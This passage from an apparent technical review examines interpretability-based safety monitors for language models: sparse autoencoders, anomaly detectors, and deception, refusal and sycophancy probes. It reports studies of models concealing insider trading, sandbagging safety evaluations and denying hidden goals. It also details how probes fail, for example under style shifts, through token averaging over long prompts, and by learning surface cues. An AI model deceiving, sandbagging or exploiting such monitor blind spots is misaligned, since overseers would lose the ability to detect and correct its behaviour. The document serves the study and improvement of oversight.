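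Using a different detector seldom helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby examples, and at 0.99 with those of a count of unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features. Combining layers helped only where single layers already had a signal. On Llama, it raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for addition from 0.925 to 1.000, but the AUROC for populations stayed at about chance.

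Some of the successes may also reflect surface cues. Detection was generally easier on an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because a detector could recognize the name. Even with more names, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better when the correct answer and the faulty rule agreed (0.828 on Mistral) than when they disagreed (0.790), so it evidently responded to the type of prompt and not specifically to wrong answers.

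The method can fail when the data shifts, as it did on a set of science questions. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", which Johnston and colleagues had not intended. Almost every test question therefore differed from the training data, whichever name it contained. The average AUROC was 0.524 on Mistral and 0.415 on Llama. Standardizing each coordinate or layer cannot fix this, because the unfamiliar answers change the activations in both normal and faulty cases.

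## Sparse autoencoders: features that rebuild one dominant direction

The anomaly detectors in the quirky-model study can flag an unusual activation without showing what makes it unusual. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into features that a researcher can inspect one at a time. But Delisle and Tan found that in models with a dominant PC1, the features that seem most important are mostly fragments of that direction and change from one training run to the next.

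### What an SAE computes, and why monitors use it

As described earlier, an SAE rebuilds an activation h as c + Σ aᵢφᵢ. It computes the feature strengths from h itself:

a = σ(W·h + b)

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the unit-length directions φᵢ to reduce the squared reconstruction error. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero, which limits the number of active features but not the size of their strengths. An older design, ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty, instead adds the sum of the strengths to the training loss.

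Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried for investigating the model's behavior. *Section 4b*, from a third party's notes on the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that used deception and reward-hacking features to check transcripts from the model's training. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If so, they would be most useful for finding misbehavior that nobody has labelled yet.

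SAEs have a weaker record at detecting known concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data, and a combination of about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built SAE probes for the Japanese firm Rakuten to detect personal data. It acknowledges that the advantage of SAE probes over linear probes is contested, but argues that most comparisons use cleaner data than real deployments provide.

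### How PC1 inflates variance explained

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, kept 64 features active per token, and was trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia. For most models, they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

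They examined two common measures of an SAE. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Ablation damage is the rise in the model's prediction loss when one feature is set to zero in the reconstruction, and researchers use it to rank features by importance.

The first measure can look excellent when PC1 dominates. Let V be the total variance and w the share along PC1. The squared reconstruction error splits into a part E₁ along PC1 and a part E₂ at right angles to it, so the reported unexplained fraction is

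u = (E₁ + E₂)/V

Outside PC1 there is only (1 − w)V of variance to explain, so the unexplained fraction there is

u(rest) = E₂/((1 − w)V)

If the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, E₁ is close to zero and

u(rest) ≈ u/(1 − w)

Delisle and Tan call 1/(1 − w) the dominance factor, where w is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1. The dominance factor approximates the ratio of these two percentages, and it matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model tested.

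| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, overall | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE explains the most variance overall of any SAE in the table, but the least outside PC1. An SAE that reproduced PC1 and replaced everything else with its average would explain 99.9% of the variance in Qwen's activations.

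The Qwen SAE did learn real structure. It left 32% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, while ordinary PCA left 47% on the same data, even with the best 64 additional components selected for each token. But a monitor that uses SAE features cannot recover information the SAE has discarded. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes on SAE reconstructions performed significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. In a model like Qwen, variance explained would barely reflect such a loss.

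### Several features for one direction

Suppose an activation is simply t·v, where v is PC1 and t is a positive number. One feature pointing along v, with strength t, rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that lean to opposite sides of v:

φ₁ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u, φ₂ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u

Here u is any unit vector at right angles to v. If both features have strength t/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly t·v. This holds for every choice of u and θ, so the training loss of a TopK SAE that allows at least two active features doesn't favor any one of them. The random starting weights determine which solution training reaches.

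Two training runs can therefore rebuild the same direction from features that look unrelated. If θ is 80 degrees and the two runs' sideways directions are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any feature from one run and any feature from the other has a magnitude of only about 0.03. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared between runs if the other run's SAE contained a feature whose cosine with it was at least 0.7.

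The same cancellation makes these features look important. When each feature is 80 degrees from v, its sideways part is about 2.8 times as long as the signal the pair rebuilds, which has length t. Removing one feature halves the component along v and leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, for a squared error of about 8.3t². The error is only t² if both are removed. Ranking features by the error from removing them one at a time will therefore put these near the top, even if the model barely uses what they represent.

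To test this on real SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. They call the features partly aligned with PC1 "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. A few SAEs also had a feature almost parallel to PC1, and those features recurred every time.

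The tiles also leave fewer active slots for other features. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features on very long vectors were at least slightly aligned with PC1. In Qwen, 27 of the 64 active features on ordinary tokens were also at least slightly aligned with it.

### The most important features recur least

The table gives the percentage of features shared between training runs. The last two columns cover the top 50 features after two of the remedies described below.

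| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed before training | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
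| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

In the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythias), about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, on average. Among 50 features picked at random, 19 to 27 would have had none. It is surprising that the most important features recur so much less often than the rest, though earlier work had already shown that some features fail to recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B appeared across seeds.

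Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that removing features that almost never recurred did less damage than removing a quarter as many features that almost always recurred. The two results are compatible, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features, in which tiles would be rare. Delisle and Tan also found that, over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89.2% of the variance, compared with 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's on GPT-2, which suggests that PC1 was probably much less dominant in the activations Gerasimov and colleagues used.

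Part of the effect in GPT-2 comes from setting features to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's strength with another value that feature takes when active, 83% of the top 50 recurred without any change to the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement raised the figure only to 27.5%.

The Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is least dominant, were hardly affected in the main test. They did worse when Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, an estimate of importance that takes less compute. Only 16% of the top 50 features then recurred in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 46.5% when they removed PC1 before training. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party notes, reports that Anthropic used gradient attribution on an SAE about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview to find causally important features. How far the problem applies there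 depends on PC1's share of the variance at that layer and on how Anthropic trained the SAE.

### Remedies and their costs

In a method they call bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component (v·x)v from each centered activation x, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 34% and the rise in prediction loss from using the reconstruction by 44%. In the other models, the unexplained variance fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. Bypass requires a new SAE and stores one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when they offset that number by reducing the active features from 64 to 63. Bypass hardly changed how often features recur across the whole dictionary.

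**Excluding aligned features afterwards.** With an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude features from the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use, and the new top 50 recurred about as often as with bypass. The method needs no retraining, but it does not improve the reconstruction, and the excluded features may matter to the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that features active on a large share of tokens serve functional roles, and Delisle and Tan note that it also identified pairs of these features aligned with PC1.

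A penalty on total strength should favor a single aligned feature over the pair of tilted features. The aligned feature rebuilds t·v with a strength of t, while the pair needs a total of t/cos θ, or 5.8t at 80 degrees. In GPT-2, adding the penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But the penalty has to be tuned for each setup, because in a second GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same penalty left almost no features active and the SAE explained nothing outside PC1.

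It also did not remove features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. They still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, but most of them now recurred. A feature that recurs is therefore not necessarily useful for a safety monitor. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known.

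ReLU SAEs include the ℓ1 penalty, and 95% to 100% of their top 50 features recurred in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. However, they reconstruct activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, a ReLU SAE with 91 active features explained 85.6% of the variance, less than a TopK SAE with 64.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) proposes whitening the activations by multiplying them by C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix, so that all directions have equal variance. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than bypass did with the same number of stored values. But it made the total error 2.4 times as large, because training no longer prioritized PC1. On Gemma-2-2B, whitening made the reconstruction outside PC1 slightly worse.

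**Normalizing the input.** OpenAI's released SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the average of each vector's coordinates and scale the vector to length 1. In that normalized space, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 is 1.03 times the overall fraction, compared with 10.9 times in the original space. Normalization makes the overall score a better measure of reconstruction outside PC1, but it doesn't necessarily improve the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan trained Qwen SAEs this way and converted the results back to the original scale, the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 32% to 47%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to normalization, because normalized training gives every token equal weight, while errors on long vectors count heavily in the original units.

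Subtracting the mean solves a separate problem, that of "dead" features, which never activate. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead features to coordinates with a large mean. The mean m adds a constant, W·m, to each feature's input, and a strongly negative constant can keep the feature switched off. With identical settings, almost no features died on GPT-2, but over 70% did on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean in all their experiments, so the tiles come from PC1's variance rather than a constant offset.

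### Released autoencoders

Many researchers download an SAE instead of training one, and the effect of PC1 varies widely between releases. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median ratio of the unexplained fraction outside PC1 to the overall unexplained fraction was between 1.02 and 1.05. The median ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, and 98.8 in Qwen Scope.

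The Qwen Scope figure is mainly due to which tokens were tested. Its developers left extremely long vectors out of training, and excluding them from testing too lowered the ratio to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. But when the SAEs were applied to all tokens at layer 7, their total error exceeded the variance they were meant to explain. A monitor built on these SAEs needs a rule for detecting and skipping such long vectors.

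The ratio also depends on text length. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, it was 8.1 on 128-token passages and 1.5 on 2,049-token passages, where first tokens are a smaller share of the text. Two reports of variance explained for the same SAE can therefore differ just because one used shorter texts.

### Choosing features by importance or by labels

A monitor that tracks the features ranked most important is the most exposed to this confound. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, nearly all of those features would be specific to one training run, and the monitor's alarms would largely respond to how an activation's length is split among the features that rebuild the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan tested whether top-ranked features control a simple behavior, the choice between "is" and "are". Editing five features from the original top 50 never succeeded in these three models. When features aligned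 with the dominant direction were excluded from the ranking, the success rate was 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 65% either way.

Even a corrected ranking measures how much a feature matters for predicting Wikipedia text. A feature for deception could be reliable and still rank low, because little of that text involves a model deceiving anyone.

Selecting features with labels largely avoids the problem. For each of four text-classification tasks, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, Delisle and Tan trained a logistic regression on the 20 features that carried the most information about the labels. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of the eight models tested. PC1 alone gave an accuracy of 38% to 40%, little better than guessing, so selection based on labels is unlikely to pick features that mainly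 rebuild it. The 20 features were still less accurate than a probe on the full activation, by 5 to 8 points in most models.

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) compared the two kinds of selection in a monitor that labels each token of a response with one of seven business topics, using 150 features from each of ten layers of Gemma 3. For one detector on the 4B model, selecting the features with the largest total activation gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.4%. Selecting the features that differed most between topics raised it to 96.4%, about the same as using the raw activations. The gap was larger on text the model wrote itself, where the share of tokens assigned to the requested topic rose from 69% to 95%. On the 1B model, the same change raised the F1 score by only about two points. Tiles have large strengths, so they could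 explain why selecting by total activation did worse on the 4B model, but Mallagundla and Patel did not measure the features' alignment with PC1.

As with concatenated layers, a penalty on large weights favors features with large strengths. To correct for this, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature by its root-mean-square strength before fitting a probe for harmful prompts.

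A monitor that relies on a single feature can also miss examples of the concept it is meant to detect, even if the feature was chosen with labels. *A is for Absorption* shows that a feature that seems to stand for one concept can fail to activate on some examples of it because a more specific feature activates instead. A "deception" feature might therefore fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature. Removing PC1 does not prevent this, because the cause is that the autoencoder is trained to keep few features active.

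## Deception and refusal probes: what supervision corrects

A probe trained on labels can learn to ignore a dominant direction that is unrelated to the label, which PCA cannot do. It does this less well when training penalizes large weights or stops early, because both favor directions with high variance. Labels do not stop a probe from learning a property that accompanies the behavior in the training data, such as the wording of a prompt. Most documented failures of deception probes involve such properties, and there is little evidence that vector length caused these failures.

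### When the scale of the activations matters

Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. Standardization and whitening both have this form. A probe with weights w and bias b keeps all its scores if we change its parameters to

w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′·c

because w′·(Ah + c) + b′ = w·h + b. If logistic regression has no penalty and training reaches a unique best solution, its predictions are therefore the same for raw and rescaled activations. Neither a layer's overall scale nor a rogue dimension affects such a probe. Dividing each vector by its own length is different, because the divisor changes from input to input.

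Real probes rarely meet these conditions. With a few hundred prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Scaling up the weights then always reduces the loss, so there is no best solution. Gradient descent instead moves toward the direction with the widest Euclidean margin between the classes. Rescaling one coordinate changes those margins and therefore the probe. A ridge penalty also depends on scale, and favors high-variance coordinates just as it favors late layers in a probe on concatenated layers.

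The optimizer also makes training depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply all activations by k, plain gradient descent behaves as if the learning rate were k² times as large, because the gradient grows by a factor of k and each change in the weights moves the score k times as far. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its factor is about k.

Early stopping connects logistic regression to the difference of means. If the weights start at zero and the classes are equally common, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

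(η/4)·(μ₊ − μ₋)

A probe stopped at this point is a difference of means. A very strong ridge penalty gives almost the same direction. Weaker penalties and longer training let the probe account for how much the activations vary in each direction.

### Correcting the difference of means

Let d = μ₊ − μ₋, and let S be the covariance of the activations within each class, assumed equal for both. Along a direction w, the class averages are w·d apart and the scores within each class have variance wᵀSw. The best direction makes the gap large relative to the spread, so it maximizes

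J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Sw = (wᵀSw / w·d)·d. The factor in front of d affects only the length of w, so

w = S⁻¹d = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) identifies this as linear discriminant analysis. Like unpenalized logistic regression, it ranks inputs the same way after any invertible rescaling. The plain difference of means is the best direction for every possible d only if S has the same variance in all directions, which is far from true of anisotropic activations.

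If both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC along any direction w is Φ(w·d / √(2wᵀSw)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first reflects the behavior, with class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The second reflects another difference between the classes, such as text length, with averages 6 apart and a standard deviation of 10. The plain difference of means is (2, 6), which is about 72 degrees away from the informative coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.68. The corrected direction is (2/1, 6/100) = (2, 0.06), with an AUROC of 0.93.

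The correction can also make a probe worse. Suppose the second coordinate instead has a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as it might if it encoded a consistent difference in punctuation. The corrected direction is then (2/1, 3/0.25) = (2, 12), which relies on punctuation far more than the plain direction (2, 3). The table also gives the AUROCs for the case where the second coordinate no longer differs between the classes after deployment.

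| Second coordinate | Direction | AUROC in training | AUROC once the second coordinate is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Plain | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Noisy | Corrected | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Clean | Plain | Above 0.999 | 0.87 |
| Clean | Corrected | Above 0.999 | 0.67 |

The correction gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within a class. A confound that predicts the label cleanly varies little within a class, so it gains weight.

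Estimating S from a few hundred examples raises the same difficulty as the full Mahalanobis distance. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix stabilizes the estimate, but a large enough multiple effectively turns the probe back into the plain difference of means. Examples of ordinary behavior are usually plentiful and may help. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had only 1 to 10 positive examples, training with many negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. Extra negatives may help by making it easier to estimate which directions vary for unrelated reasons. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test the difference of means or its corrected version.

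The plain direction can work well. In the newsletter piece *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports that it separated deceptive from honest responses to the same scenario with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B. It matched logistic regression and small neural networks trained on the same activations. We would expect this match if high-variance directions contributed little to the difference between the classes.

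### A small experiment on refusal and sycophancy

In June 2026, an independent researcher posted a small experiment comparing plain and corrected directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher removed the single direction p with the most variance within the classes and then recomputed the difference of means, a simpler correction than multiplying by S⁻¹.

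The cosine between the two directions therefore has a simple meaning. If p has length 1, the corrected direction is d − (p·d)p, and

cosine² = 1 − (p·d)²/‖d‖²

The third column of the table gives the share of the plain direction's squared length that lies along p, calculated as one minus the square of the reported cosine.

| Model and behavior | Cosine | Share along p | Reported effect of the correction |
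|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 0.12 | 99% | Plain direction judged to be almost all confound |
| Gemma 2, refusal | 0.54 | 71% | Helped |
| Llama 3, refusal | At least 0.92 | At most 15% | Hurt slightly |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | 1.00 | About 0% | None |

The researcher judged each direction by removing it from the residual stream and checking whether the behavior became less common. In Gemma 2, removing the plain direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the corrected one cut it by 17 points.

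This result concerns control of the behavior, so it is weak evidence of how well a monitor using either direction would detect refusals. The researcher reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but also lists 0.49 for the plain direction on Mistral. The rule for choosing between the directions, a cosine of 0.80, came from the same data the researcher used to evaluate it. The experiment still suggests that one high-variance direction can dominate a difference of means in a real model. The researcher did not test what that direction represented, but suggested formality, sentence length or the register of the prompt. Vector length is another possibility.

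### Apollo Research's deception probes

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, published one of the best-known tests of deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple data and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

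Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe a training set in which each short factual statement appeared twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression probe was then trained to identify which prompt came before the statement. Training excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true.

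Because the pairing puts the same statements in both classes, the topic, punctuation and length of the reply cannot predict the label. Any difference in activation norm between the classes must come from the prompt. But the prompt predicts the label perfectly, so the probe may learn to recognize an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

The probes in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, though, because the main probe responded far less to chat unrelated to deception. The paper suggests that this probe may partly detect text about deception, so its false-alarm rate on honest discussions of deception could be well above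 1%.

The probe also flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, and at least one plainly honest response for no obvious reason. Sometimes the individual token scores looked reasonable, but averaging them misclassified the response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defense.

Apollo Research also trained a probe on role-playing scenarios. It separated honest from deceptive responses but could not distinguish deceptive responses from the ordinary chat responses used as controls. Another probe used the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" filled in. It separated deceptive responses from controls almost perfectly.

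Natarajan and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They standardized every coordinate and used a ridge penalty, but did not vary the scaling. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They tried only three layers, so 2.7% may understate how much the layer matters.

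With Apollo's original instruction pair, the probe's AUROC was only 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark in which models face pressure to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones. Yet on nine of ten test sets, probes trained on part of the set reached at least 0.993 on the rest. The standardized activations therefore contained enough information for a linear probe to separate honest from deceptive responses in those sets, although some of that accuracy may come from surface cues specific to each set.

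Instruction pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception raised the average AUROC by 0.108, and the result on that part of MASK rose to 0.697. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each test set from the results on that same set. Still, the variation between pairs is strong evidence that the training contrast matters more than the other choices they tested.

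### How the Gemini and FIBS probes handle scale

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Adam and a small weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They describe rescaling the activations only in a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated system for writing and improving programs. That probe applies LayerNorm to its input. Its weighted error rate was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the probe they selected for further experiments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two probes differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LayerNorm.

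Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and describe their scaling in detail. They trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, their dataset of false and honest statements. The linear probe for each layer computes

s(h) = w·h/κ + b

where κ is the root-mean-square norm of that layer's activations over 512 training examples. This puts the layers on a common scale, but a rogue dimension remains just as dominant within its layer. A second kind replaces w with a small neural network. The other two combine layers and tokens before giving a score. One, which they call EFC, uses the average and covariance of the activations across tokens. The other, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer.

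| Probe | Layers | Tokens | Scaling | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, linear | One | Response without its last five tokens, averaged | Each coordinate standardized | Ridge |
| Kramár and colleagues, linear | One | Whole prompt, averaged | None described | Weight decay of 0.003 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, linear | Six, with scores averaged | One near the end | Each layer divided by its typical norm | None |
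| Hollinsworth and colleagues, EFC | Six, joined | Final user and assistant turns | Each token's vector set to a fixed length in each layer | None |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, axial | Six, read jointly | Final user and assistant turns | Each layer centered and divided by its typical size | None |

Every kind of probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did best without weight decay. The learning rate mattered far more. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the linear probe's validation loss fell from 0.620 at the lowest rate they tried to 0.339 at the highest, where it was still improving. Guessing would give 0.693. The data and the form of the probe were the same throughout, so the whole difference came from training. With Adam, multiplying the activations by a constant acts much like multiplying the learning rate, so leaving out κ could have had an effect of similar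 size.

Kramár and colleagues had a related problem with their linear probe. On 12 public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, it had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. They list 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, which lets Adam change each weight by only about 0.1 in total. If this experiment used those settings, the probe could have made poor use of features with small activations. A linear probe can therefore do badly because of the scale of the activations, even when they contain the information it needs.

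Comparing EFC with the axial probe also provides indirect evidence about whether a detector needs vector length. EFC first scales every vector to the same length, so it cannot use length, while the axial probe keeps differences in length between tokens. On held-out FIBS examples, EFC had an AUROC of 0.997 and the axial probe 0.998. Both scored about 0.98 on SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model on which the linear probe reached only 0.89. The two detectors differ in more than scaling, but evidently a detector can perform this well without the norm.

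### Which tokens enter the score

Averaging over tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 harmful tokens make up about 0.01% of the average. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts.

Another tested version applies a linear probe trained in the same way but takes the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. It missed 1.7% of those attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%, and 75.4% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, up from 8.2%. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so this method confounds the score with length. The selected probe computes an average with learned weights over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

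Vector length can also affect a probe's average score over tokens. For a linear probe, this average equals the score of the average activation. A vector 100 times as long as the others contributes as much to the average activation as 100 of them pointing the same way, so a few massive activations could dominate the score of a whole response if the probe gives their direction any weight. Scaling each token's vector to the same length before averaging prevents this, but scaling the average afterwards does not.

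Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoid averaging over long transcripts by adding a follow-up question, such as whether the model did anything the user did not ask for. They score the transcript once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then subtract one score from the other. The subtraction cancels anything that shifts both scores equally, including transcript length. The wording of the question still matters for small models. On SHADE-Arena, it changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

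### Text that reveals the label

A probe may detect a behavior only because the text openly mentions it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The study also trained models to show a behavior without putting it into words. On these models, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, the latter hardly better than chance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The norm could have caused this loss by itself only if the text that verbalizes the behavior also changed the norm. Removing that text would be the right test in either case.

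Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in a setting where the text alone is not enough to tell whether a model is lying. They used fine-tuned models that have hidden goals and deny having them. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but the denial was true for only one of them. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even with the models' written reasoning removed.

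The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 across the eight models with hidden goals. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but only 0.63 for the one trained to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this model might not believe it had the goal when asked. The results show that the probe detects more than visible wording in these cases. A simpler measurement, the models' own probabilities of answering yes or no, did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

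These results are compatible with the large losses from removing textual evidence. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. FIBS contains many more kinds of falsehood than a typical training set, and its classes are balanced for length. The follow-up question may also lead the model to represent whether its own answer is true.

### Style and the limits of the training data

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model, but they failed when the writing style changed. Across eight styles, including pirate speech and formal academic prose, the average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model, according to Papernotes' third-party summary of the paper.

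Training on several styles brought the average back to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. The activations must therefore have contained a usable signal all along, but probes trained on the original data had not learned to separate it from style.

The covariance correction shows how this can happen. Return to a behavior coordinate with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and add a style coordinate that hardly varies in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 examples per class, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.01 in it. The corrected weights are then

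(2/1, 0.01/0.01) = (2, 1)

The probe has an AUROC of about 0.92 in training. If real users write in many styles and the standard deviation of the style coordinate rises to 10, the AUROC falls to 0.61. Including those styles in training would give the coordinate a chance gap of about 1 and a weight of only 1/100, which would keep the AUROC at about 0.92. A supervised probe can learn to discount only the variation in its training data, and standardizing the coordinates does not add the missing variation.

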